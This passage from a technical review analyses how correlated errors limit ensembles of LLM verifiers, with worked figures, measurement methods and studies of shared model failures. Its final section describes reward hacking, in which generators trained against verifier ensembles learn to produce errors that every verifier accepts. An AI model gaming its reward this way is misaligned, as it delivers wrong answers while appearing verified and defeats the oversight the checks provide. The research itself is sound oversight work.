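These percentages are error rates among accepted answers, while residual error counts delivered errors as a share of all queries. With five correlated verifiers, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, but the residual error is 0.5 × 0.049, or about 2.5% of queries, because the ensemble rejects many answers.

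The factor of 3,000 overstates the problem because it compares a small number with a minute one. Ten correlated verifiers still cut the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 23% to under 2%. But correlation raises the number of verifiers needed to reach a given target. Getting below 1% would take four independent verifiers but takes 15 correlated ones. Getting below 0.1% would take six independent verifiers, compared with roughly 65 correlated ones.

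The requirement grows so fast because J no longer falls exponentially. With m verifiers, the errors that survive are mainly those whose p is within about 1/m of 1, since at least one verifier will probably reject any error that is easier to catch. The share of such errors shrinks as a power of m, and for large m, J is proportional to m⁻ʷ. The exponent w is larger when nearly undetectable errors are rarer. In the worked case, doubling a large ensemble divides J by about 3, whereas under independence it would square J, so that one in a thousand would become one in a million.

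Han chose a correlation of 0.3 to illustrate a moderate case and did not take it from real verifiers. The paper tests its theory only on simulated verdicts. Still, for any distribution, each added verifier achieves less than the one before unless all wrong answers are equally convincing.

### Errors that no verifier catches

In the power-law case, J still reaches zero eventually, because each verifier has some chance of rejecting any wrong answer. Han then adds a group of errors that every verifier accepts (p = 1), which brings back the residual agreement, a. If the generator is right half the time and a is 0.1, at most 91% of accepted answers can be correct, however many verifiers of that kind are used.

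A small change in a makes little practical difference. Suppose verifiers accept that hard-to-catch tenth of the errors 97% of the time instead of always. In theory, there is then no limit to how much of the error added verifiers can remove. But 89% of those errors still survive four verifiers and 74% survive ten, so in any ensemble an operator is likely to pay for, they behave much like errors that no verifier catches. Han also notes that the two cases are hard to tell apart from a handful of verdicts per answer.

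Better individual verifiers may not help with these errors either. Littlewood raises the possibility, for hardware and software, that improving each component removes its individual faults but leaves the common ones, which would then make up a growing share of the total. He found little hard evidence either way. The equivalent for verifiers would be β falling from one model release to the next while *a* stays the same.

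The verdict correlation isn't enough to tell which of these situations applies. It determines J for two verifiers, but J can still vary widely for larger ensembles. In all three distributions below, β and the verdict correlation are both 0.3.

| Verifiers (m) | J if 59% of errors have p = 0.51 and the rest are always caught | J with Han's Beta distribution | J if 11% of errors are never caught and the rest have p = 0.21 |
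|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.018 | 0.114 |

With ten verifiers, the two outer columns differ by a factor of about 160. In the right-hand case, an operator should stop after two or three verifiers, since J is 0.122 with three and can't fall below 0.114 however many are added. In the left-hand case, each further verifier still removes almost half of the remaining errors. This difference is why Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together. Han's one-parameter results depend on the Beta shape, but the flattening curve and the ceiling do not.

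### Does one probability per answer fit a mixed ensemble?

Han recommends verifiers from different model families, or ones that use different kinds of evidence. But the theory behind this advice assumes that every verifier has the same probability p of accepting a given wrong answer. That assumption suits repeated calls to one model, where p is how often the model accepts the answer. It fits less well when one verifier is a language model and another runs the code, because the model may almost always accept a wrong answer that never passes the tests.

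Han treats the single-p model as exact for repeated calls and for verifiers from one family with the same blind spots. Verifiers from different families each need their own probability for each answer, so Han regards the single-p model as a first approximation there. In that approximation, adding a less similar verifier would mean fewer errors with p near 1, which raises the exponent w and lowers a. Han proposes a fuller model, in which each probability combines a part common to all verifiers with a part specific to the family, but leaves it for later work.

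The reply is right about the direction of the effect but gives no way to calculate its size. It also leaves out the better-than-independent mixtures that Littlewood and Miller showed to be possible, because J can never be below βᵐ in a model with a single p.

The single-p model still has two uses for mixed ensembles. If an operator draws verifiers at random from a large pool, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, p becomes the share of the pool that accepts a given answer, and the formula gives the correct J on average over the draws. For verifiers chosen on purpose, the formula gives a worst case, because the product of m probabilities can't exceed the average of their m-th powers. If the verdicts are independent once the answer is fixed, a mixed ensemble therefore accepts no more wrong answers than the average of the unmixed ensembles of the same size built from its members.

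For example, suppose four calls to one model would leave a J of 0.12 and four calls to another would leave 0.10. Two calls to each would then leave at most 0.11, and could leave close to zero if the two models miss different errors. An operator can't use the theory to predict where in that range a given pair of models will fall.

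## Measuring shared failure in current models

An operator has to measure J for a particular set of real verifiers, because neither the theory nor the simulation gives its value. Researchers have measured shared failure in real models many times, but they have usually counted how often models get the same questions wrong or how often a panel's majority is wrong, and neither measure is J.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

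Many reports of shared failure give the average correlation between pairs of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models this average doesn't determine how often they all fail together. The proof uses a three-model example, which works equally well for three verifiers judging the same 100 wrong answers.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
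| Wrong answers that no verifier accepts | 25 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that exactly one accepts | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong answers that exactly two accept | 75 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that all three accept | 0 | 25 |
| Total that each verifier accepts | 50 | 50 |
| Total that both members of each pair accept | 25 | 25 |
| J for three verifiers | 0 | 0.25 |

Ensemble A stops every wrong answer, while ensemble B lets a quarter of them through. In both ensembles, each verifier has a β of 0.50 and each pair jointly accepts 25 wrong answers, as many as two independent verifiers would, so the verdict correlation is zero for every pair. An operator who tested only pairs would conclude that the verifiers were independent and predict a J of 0.125 for both ensembles.

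The range is also wide with less contrived numbers. In the running example with 10 shared misses, each verifier accepts 40 of the 100 wrong answers and each pair jointly accepts 20. With those totals, J for three verifiers could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

Repeated calls to one model can't behave like either ensemble in the table. If each wrong answer has a fixed chance of being accepted on any call, zero correlation between calls means that this chance is the same for every wrong answer, so the calls are independent. The problem arises when the verifiers are different models, which is the case that matters for a decorrelated ensemble.

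### How many wrong answers a measurement needs

The direct way to measure J is to run all m verifiers on the same wrong answers and count how many of those answers they all accept. This requires an oracle to identify wrong answers but no theory, and the difficulty is finding enough of them.

Suppose four verifiers check 300 labelled wrong answers and never all accept the same one. J could still be about 1%, because a J of 1% would give this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Zero joint acceptances among n wrong answers puts a 95% upper limit on J of about 3/n. With a base error rate of 0.10, an operator has to label about 3,000 answers to find 300 wrong ones, and about 30,000 to lower the limit to 0.1%.

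A sample of 300 wrong answers is still enough to tell a good ensemble from a mediocre one. In the running example, four independent verifiers would all accept about 8 of the 300, while four that all miss the same 10% of wrong answers would all accept about 33.

The wrong answers used to measure shared failure have to come from the generator in use. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested verifiers on wrong answers to questions about medical images, using 180 combinations of dataset, generator and verifier. The verifiers weren't told which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. If one verifier is the same model as the generator, a test on another model's errors will probably make the ensemble look better than it is.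 Iyengar likewise recommends measuring a verifier again whenever the generator changes.

Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. At least 36 models chose the same option on seven of these questions, and the study attributes at least some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

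A few such flaws can badly distort a measurement of J. In the running example, suppose the key is wrong for 1% of questions. About 9 of the 900 correct answers will look wrong, and good verifiers will accept all 9. Four independent verifiers with a true J of 2.6% would appear to have a J of nearly 11%, about what a residual agreement of 0.10 would produce. An operator can guard against this by rereading the answers that were marked wrong but accepted by every verifier, since there will be few of them.

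### Two verdicts for the correlation, fifty for the ceiling

Han shows how to learn more from each wrong answer when the ensemble consists of repeated calls to one verifier. The operator sets the model's temperature above zero, so that its output varies randomly, and asks for several verdicts on the same answer.

Two verdicts per wrong answer are enough to estimate the verdict correlation. β is the share of all verdicts that are acceptances, and J(2) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts both times. The correlation is then

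(J(2) − β²) / (β(1 − β))

In the earlier example of 50 obvious and 50 subtle errors, the verifier on average accepts 25 of the 100 wrong answers twice, 30 once and 45 never. That makes 80 acceptances in 200 verdicts, so β is 0.40. J(2), the share accepted twice, is 0.25. The correlation is therefore 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38, which matches the value calculated from the acceptance rates.

With R verdicts per wrong answer, an operator can estimate J for any ensemble of up to R calls. To estimate J(m), the operator finds the share of all possible groups of m verdicts that contain only acceptances for each wrong answer, then averages these shares over all the wrong answers. For example, if the verifier accepts an answer in four calls out of five, 6 of the 10 possible pairs are double acceptances, so that answer contributes 0.6 to the average for J(2). Predicting J for more than R calls requires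 an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as Han's Beta curve.

Han tested the estimators on synthetic verdicts for 4,000 cases. With a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per case gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact one. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. A real generator with a q of 0.10 would have to answer 40,000 questions to supply 4,000 errors.

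Estimating the ceiling set by errors that the verifier never catches takes far more data. Han generated synthetic verdicts for the two cases described earlier, in which the verifier accepts a tenth of the errors either every time or 97% of the time. The two sets of data looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error, but with 50 the estimator could distinguish them. It estimated the share of uncatchable errors at 0.100 in the first case and 0.000 in the second.

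A verifier that accepts an error 97% of the time will accept it in all five of five checks in 86% of cases, but in all 50 of 50 checks in only 22%. Collecting 50 verdicts on each of 4,000 errors takes 200,000 calls, compared with 8,000 for measuring the correlation.

Few operators need to pay for this. Someone deciding whether to make four calls per answer needs J(4) and can get it directly from four verdicts per wrong answer. The ceiling matters only for ensembles much larger than the one tested.

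None of this solves the problem of mixed ensembles. One verdict from each of two different models gives J for that pair, but Chen's example shows that this may reveal little about a third model.

### Models that get the same questions wrong

Knight and Leveson's 1986 software experiment is the precedent for measuring joint failure directly. They ran all 27 programs on the same inputs, so they could count joint failures instead of inferring them from each program's failure rate. Two large studies have done much the same with language models and test questions. In both, the models answered the questions themselves rather than judging other answers.

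*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data come from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). On Helm, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

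Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two models with nothing else in common would agree on wrong answers more often than random picking predicts. If one of three wrong options attracted 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, two unrelated models would agree about 54% of the time when both were wrong. This makes the finding weaker evidence that the models are copies of one another, but the finding is still a reason for caution about ensembles, because a tempting wrong answer gets past the verifiers whatever makes it tempting.

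More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes. In the Helm regression, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on about 74% of their shared errors, while having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. The pattern is weaker on Hugging Face, where the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared developer about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8.

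These agreement rates can be used to calculate β for a verifier that grades by comparing answers with its own. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of this kind. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its β is the share of the generator's errors on which the judge also errs, multiplied by the agreement rate. If the judge errs on half of the generator's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, β is 0.30. As expected, the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. β is harder to predict from these data for a verifier that reads a worked solution, since it may spot a mistake in a problem it could not have solved.

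Kim and colleagues looked only at pairs of models. Chen counted how often every model in a large pool failed on the same question, using models current in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Chen writes β for this all-wrong rate, which is not the false acceptance rate. The last column is calculated from the accuracies Chen reports.

| Test | Models | Questions | Questions all models got wrong | Questions the best model got wrong |
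|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 54 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 11 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, multiple choice) | 52 | 130 | 0 | 20 |

Chen then checked whether pairwise correlations could have predicted that all 67 models would fail on 5.2% of MATH-500 questions. Chen used a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that assigns each model a hidden score on each question and counts a failure when the score falls below a threshold. The hidden scores follow a bell curve and are correlated between models. The copula predicted a rate of 2.1% when fitted to the average correlation and 2.3% when fitted to every pair separately. The true rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

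The shortfall grows with the size of the pool. Chen drew random subsets of the 67 models and found no shortfall for two models, where pairwise data are sufficient by definition, and a steady rise to 2.5 for the full pool. A small group of questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern, much as residual agreement does for verifiers. A pool of three or four verifiers is probably near the low end of this range, so pairwise data may mislead less there than for 67 models.

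Using the wrong correlation in the copula is a more basic mistake and can cause a much larger error. The correct input is the correlation between hidden scores, which was 0.78, not the correlation between right-or-wrong results, which was 0.53. Using 0.53 gives a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16%, which is too low by a factor of 32. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis contained this mistake.

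Question format also mattered. When Chen removed the answer options from the GPQA questions and had models write their own answers, all 18 models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Five LLMs graded these answers. The rate falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough to mark an answer correct, and rises to 24.1% if all five must approve. With options to choose from, a weak model will sometimes guess correctly, so the models in a large pool are rarely all wrong on the same question.

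These results can be related more closely to J by treating the best model as the generator and the others as verifiers that solve each problem themselves. On MATH-500, all 66 other models also fail on 17 of the best model's 54 errors. J therefore can't exceed 0.31, and it will be lower if the wrong answers differ, since a verifier of this kind accepts only a matching answer. The GPQA result of no joint failures in 130 questions is also less reassuring on this scale, because the best model made only 20 errors, and zero joint failures in 20 is consistent with a J of up to 0.14.

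These counts are so small that a few faulty answer keys could affect the results. For the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader, which removes most of that risk. On MATH-500, a few bad keys among the 17 failures would noticeably shrink the gap between the true rate and the predictions.

### Panels that vote

A judge panel is closer to a verifier ensemble, because several models give a verdict on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and labelled the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

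The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation), where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

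All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be about 0.04, which is the product of the nine error rates multiplied by 1,000.

The figure of 2.18 applies to averaging and voting. It is calculated from pairwise correlations alone and has no fixed relation to J. In the earlier comparison of three distributions, β and the correlation are both 0.3 and ten verifiers are worth 2.7 votes in every case, yet J ranges from 0.0007 to 0.114.

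Kohli's counts allow a more direct calculation of J. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, so they all chose the same wrong label on the other 29. We can treat one judge as the generator and the other eight as verifiers that label each item themselves and accept only a matching label. The generator then makes between 282 and 356 errors, depending on the judge, and all eight verifiers accept 29 of them. J is therefore 8% to 10%.

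J would be much lower if the verifiers failed independently. The correlations imply that each of the other judges also errs on about 59% of the items that the generator gets wrong. Their β can't be higher than that, so eight independent verifiers would have a J of at most about 1.5%. Even with their shared errors, the eight judges together stop at least 90% of the wrong labels, but they also reject more than half of the correct ones.

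The panel was worth few votes even on items with a clear answer. Many of the items had none, because Kohli deliberately drew equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is known, it was worth 1.99.

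Kohli also argues that difficulty explains little of the shared error. A simulated panel whose members voted independently within each of three difficulty levels reached about 94% accuracy, compared with the real panel's 72.0%, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the total shortfall. This result is compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which uneven difficulty is the whole cause of shared error, because the two define difficulty differently. Eckhardt and Lee define an input's difficulty as the share of programs that fail on it, while Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and inputs that people find ambiguous need not be hard for models.

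Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling on a larger scale in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about common sense, facts, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving up to 125 votes per question. None of five ways of combining the votes consistently beat a single answer. Majority voting raised one model's accuracy on factual questions from 74% to 80% but lowered another's accuracy on expert questions from 12% to 9%. With only 35 expert questions, that drop could easily be noise.

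This is evidence against voting, but it applies only partly to the any-dissent rule, under which one objection is enough to stop a wrong answer. In a separate test on MATH problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In the other 47% of cases their answers differed, so verifiers that solved the problem themselves would have had grounds to object.

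Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested for agreement on questions with no correct answer. They showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scale corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for B could not by itself explain this result. The models must have been responding to the same features of the strings, perhaps just which letters appeared in them. The researchers conclude that shared knowledge can't be the only source of correlated answers. The experiment doesn't show how much these shared responses contribute to errors on real questions.

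### Accept-or-reject verdicts on the same answers

In July 2026, Han knew of no measurement of the correlation between verdicts for a real generator and verifier. Since then, nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of J for different models under the any-dissent rule. Huang and colleagues applied the rule to real proofs, but they called one model repeatedly. Three other studies contain relevant verdicts.

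*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on whether a text meets a written criterion. Three LLMs judged the same 84 cases that a decision model had gotten wrong with high confidence. They repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, or 87%, when about 121 repeats were expected. Confident mistakes are likely to be the most persuasive, so the rate for ordinary mistakes is probably lower. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, since the raters were unanimous on only 5 of the 72 mistakes from tests with several raters per case. The other 12 mistakes came from health questions on which the physicians all agreed.

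Models can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can spot invented citations, two models were both right on 620 of 1,119 entries, both wrong on 274 and split on 225. Independent models with the same average error rate would both be wrong on at most about 134. Most of the shared errors were false alarms about genuine references, so they provide little evidence about whether the two models accept the same wrong answers.

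Iyengar's data come closest to J, because they consist of verdicts from eight different LLM judges on the same wrong answers. The judges share blind spots. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers received at least six acceptances, and the judges' average acceptance rate was 50.7%. If both figures describe the same set of answers, eight independent judges would give six or more acceptances to only about 15% of them, and to even fewer if some judges were more lenient than others.

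The same two figures imply that J for four judges picked at random from the eight lies between about 0.07 and 0.35. The low end is close to the value under independence, but it is implausible because it requires that no wrong answer was accepted by seven or eight judges. Both figures also fit a simple pattern in which a wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted by any number of judges from zero to eight. J would then be 0.20 for four judges and 0.11 for all eight, compared with 0.07 and 0.004 under independence.

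Iyengar tested these judges with majority voting, not the any-dissent rule. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% on MATH-500 but lowered it by a quarter on the science questions of GPQA. We can infer almost nothing about J from the MATH-500 result, because when judges accept about half of all wrong answers, their majority can also accept about half whether or not they make the same mistakes. Overlap matters a great deal under the any-dissent rule. If J is 0.20, adding three judges removes about 60% of the errors the first judge lets through, compared with 87% if the judges were independent.

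## Choosing verifiers that fail on different answers

Under the any-dissent rule, a second verifier reduces error only by rejecting wrong answers that the first one accepts, because the first already stops the rest. Decorrelating an ensemble therefore means lowering the chance that a new verifier accepts the errors that all the current ones accept.

Suppose the present verifier accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers, and the operator has tested two candidates, B and C, on all 100.

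| Wrong answers accepted | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 that the present verifier accepts | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) |
| Of the 80 that the present verifier rejects | 1 (about 1%) | 24 (30%) |
| Of all 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Delivered if the candidate joins the present verifier | 9 | 6 |

Verifier C is a better addition than verifier B, even though B's false acceptance rate is a third of C's. B mostly catches errors that the existing verifier already catches.

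The ranking depends on which verifiers are already running. An operator who can run only one should pick B, which leaves 10 errors on its own. Keeping the present verifier alongside B stops only one more error and doubles the number of calls. B and C might be the best pair, but we can't tell from these counts, since anywhere from 0 to 7 errors could get past both.

The verdict correlation with the present verifier is about 0.58 for B and zero for C. But a low correlation alone is not a reason to add a verifier. One that accepted 60% of errors in both groups would also have a correlation of zero, and would leave 12 errors. An independent verifier is a better addition than B only if its β is below 45%.

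Comparing candidate verifiers takes few calls but many labels. Each candidate only has to judge the wrong answers that the current verifier accepts, and 300 labelled wrong answers yield only 60 of these. With 60, the measured gap between B and C has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, while the true gap is 15. With 1,000 labelled wrong answers, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

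### A second call or a second prompt

Calling the same model again removes only the luck of the draw, since both calls share the same weights, training and prompt.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the equivalent limit for generators. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models answer trivia and science questions once without randomness and 15 times with it. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling can therefore expose a smaller share of a large model's errors than of a small one's.

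Tan and his co-authors then tested methods for detecting errors, scoring each by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, a method based on disagreement between samples scored 88% on the inconsistent errors and 46% on the self-consistent ones, slightly below chance. Part of that drop was inevitable, because they had selected the self-consistent errors for agreement between samples. Asking the model whether its own answer was true is closer to verification, and that score also fell, from 76% to 63%.

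A model that makes the same error in fifteen samples may not always make it, but if it does so nearly every time, exposing the error by sampling again usually takes many more calls.

A new prompt can remove errors that come from how the operator presents the answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested one such effect by placing the same mistake either in a model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. On average, 14 open models without extended reasoning corrected the mistake 64.5% less often when it appeared as their own. Adding "Wait" after the mistake closed most of this gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it but didn't use it.

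Tsui's 64.5% figure is a relative gap measured on inserted mistakes, but Han cites it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, as if someone else had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest.

Tsui's result gives an operator little reason to pay to run a second prompt. A separate verifier call already presents the answer as outside text, so the first verifier gets the benefit Tsui found. Two different instructions, such as "find the mistake" and "solve the problem yourself and compare", might still lead a model to miss different errors, but Tsui's experiment doesn't test this because it changes only who appears to have written the mistake.

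### A different model family or training run

A verifier from another model family has different weights, a different training recipe and at least some different training text, but both verifiers may still reproduce the same widespread misconceptions.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This low overlap is encouraging, but it is partly due to Llama being a much larger model that is right more often. The figure also excludes questions on which Llama made the same error only some of the time.

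A second experiment separates the effect of model family from that of ability a little better. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was wrong. A probe of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.825 (chance is 0.5) on that model's self-consistent science errors. The researchers then had a second model read the same answers and combined a probe of that model with the first probe.

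| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The two 3B models did equally well alone, but the one from outside the generator's family added almost twice as much to the original probe. Size mattered more than family, since Qwen2.5-72B, from the generator's own family, beat the combination with the small Llama model. The gaps between families are only about 0.01 and come from one generator and one set of questions, so they suggest that changing family helps but don't establish how much.

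Two models that differ only in their random seed can make different errors, if the seeds differ from the start of pretraining. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which resemble verifiers but return a score instead of a verdict. They pretrained a language model five times, varying only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times on human preferences, again varying only the seed. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 candidate answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

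The team built ensembles of five reward models by averaging their scores. In a summarisation task, the ensemble picked one of many generated summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an unselected summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five from separate pretraining runs. Varying the fine-tuning seed removed about 14% of the single model's losses, and varying the pretraining seed removed about 32%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

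Few operators can pretrain a model five times, but operators can find out which base model a verifier uses. Two specialised verifiers from different vendors may both be fine-tuned from the same open model, in which case their errors probably overlap more than one would expect from separate vendors.

### Evidence that the other verifiers lack

Aksu's limit on verifiers that share their material applies even to two models from different families, because both read the same question and answer. Running code, retrieving sources and checking proofs formally each add new information. How convincing the code looks doesn't affect the result of running it. A verifier that looks up a source doesn't rely on the out-of-date memory that other verifiers may share. A formal proof checker replaces a model's impression of each step with a mechanical test.

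These checks can also miss errors. Code can pass its tests and fail on inputs they omit, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A retrieved page may repeat a common mistake, and a proof checker will approve a valid proof of the wrong statement if someone has mistranslated the question. If a language model writes the tests, chooses the page or translates the question, its mistakes can carry over into the new check.

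A much older experiment shows that new evidence can have a large effect. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (1999), Tumer and Ghosh trained small neural networks to identify four underwater objects from sonar, using two types of network and two sets of measurements extracted from the same signals. Individual networks misclassified between 6.8% and 10.9% of the test cases.

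| What differs between the networks | Correlation between their errors | Error rate after averaging seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the training run | 0.77 to 0.89 | 6.0% to 10.4% |
| The type of network | 0.21 to 0.38 | 6.1% to 8.1% |
| The set of measurements | −0.21 to −0.06 | 3.4% to 4.2% |

The best and worst single networks were of the same type but used different measurements. Averaging three runs of the best one gave an error rate of 6.2%, while averaging three networks drawn from both gave 3.7%. Tumer and Ghosh averaged the networks' outputs, so their error rates can't be converted into a J for the any-dissent rule, but the correlations depend only on the individual networks.

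Checks based on different evidence can also have error rates very different from a language model's. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, tested programs that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers. Such programs need an answer key, so for live queries an operator would need a substitute, such as a thorough set of tests for code.

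### When diversity makes each verifier worse

A developer can also make verifiers' errors less correlated, for example by training each verifier on a different part of the data or by hiding some of the input from each. Tumer and Ghosh warn that a classifier that learns from less data may become less accurate, which can cancel the gain from lower correlation.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 20% of errors, and each accepts 45% of the errors that the other accepts, so 9% get past both. The developer retrains them on separate halves of the data. Their misses become fully independent, but each verifier's acceptance rate for errors, β, rises to 30%. The share that gets past both is still 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and it would have increased if β had risen above 30%.

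The separate pretraining runs avoided this problem because every model received full training, which also made them expensive. An operator can get a similar benefit without paying for training by picking another developer's verifier. Choosing among finished models is therefore safer than splitting a limited supply of training data, provided the operator still measures how many of the wrong answers that get past the current verifier also get past each candidate.

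### Training the generator against the ensemble

The discussion so far assumes a fixed generator. In reinforcement learning, a developer may use the ensemble's verdicts as the reward, so the generator learns to produce answers that the ensemble accepts. An answer is rewarded only if every verifier accepts it. Errors that all of them miss therefore get the same reward as correct answers, and training favours those errors over ones that any verifier would catch.

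Suppose a generator gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and 6 of these get past the ensemble. If training eliminates 80 of the errors that the ensemble catches but none of the 6 it misses, J rises from 6% to 30%, though users still receive 6 wrong answers. If the generator also learns to make the kind of error the ensemble accepts on 20 more questions, users receive 26 wrong answers. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking, because the generator increases its reward by exploiting the ensemble's mistakes.

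When Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators against reward models, hacking was most common with single models, still frequent with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and rarest with ensembles whose members came from separate runs. But even the most diverse ensembles rewarded five habits. In one task, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. In another, summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble scored these habits highly, so averaging the scores did not prevent them. Using the lowest of the five scores, the closest of their rules to any-dissent, worked worse overall than the alternatives, though slightly better than averaging for some of the smaller models.

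Later designs were mostly meant to reduce the computing resources such ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a shared model with several output layers, and cites a comparison in which ensembles with a small set of added weights for each member were harder to hack than ensembles that varied only the output layer. This fits the evidence from the seeds, where members with less in common gave better protection.

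Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, came closer to testing the any-dissent rule. They trained a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but accuracy then collapsed with much longer training while the reward kept rising.

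They then used four evaluators from four families, one of which was the model in training, and averaged the logarithms of their probabilities. This average increases with the product of the probabilities, which is the chance that four independent evaluators would all say yes, so the reward was a softened version of the any-dissent rule. Accuracy still collapsed, because the generator found formulaic solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. All four were small models, so a stronger ensemble might have delayed the collapse.

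Stronger verifiers do help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B generator on medical and scientific questions, using a verifier that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three frontier models from different developers, none of them used in training, checked the same criteria. The researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members.

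With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and showed no upward trend. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both verifiers made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, such as passing a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this reflects a basic limit of checking against written criteria. But both verifiers come from OpenAI, so similar training may partly explain the match, and they could still be making the same kinds of mistake on different answers.

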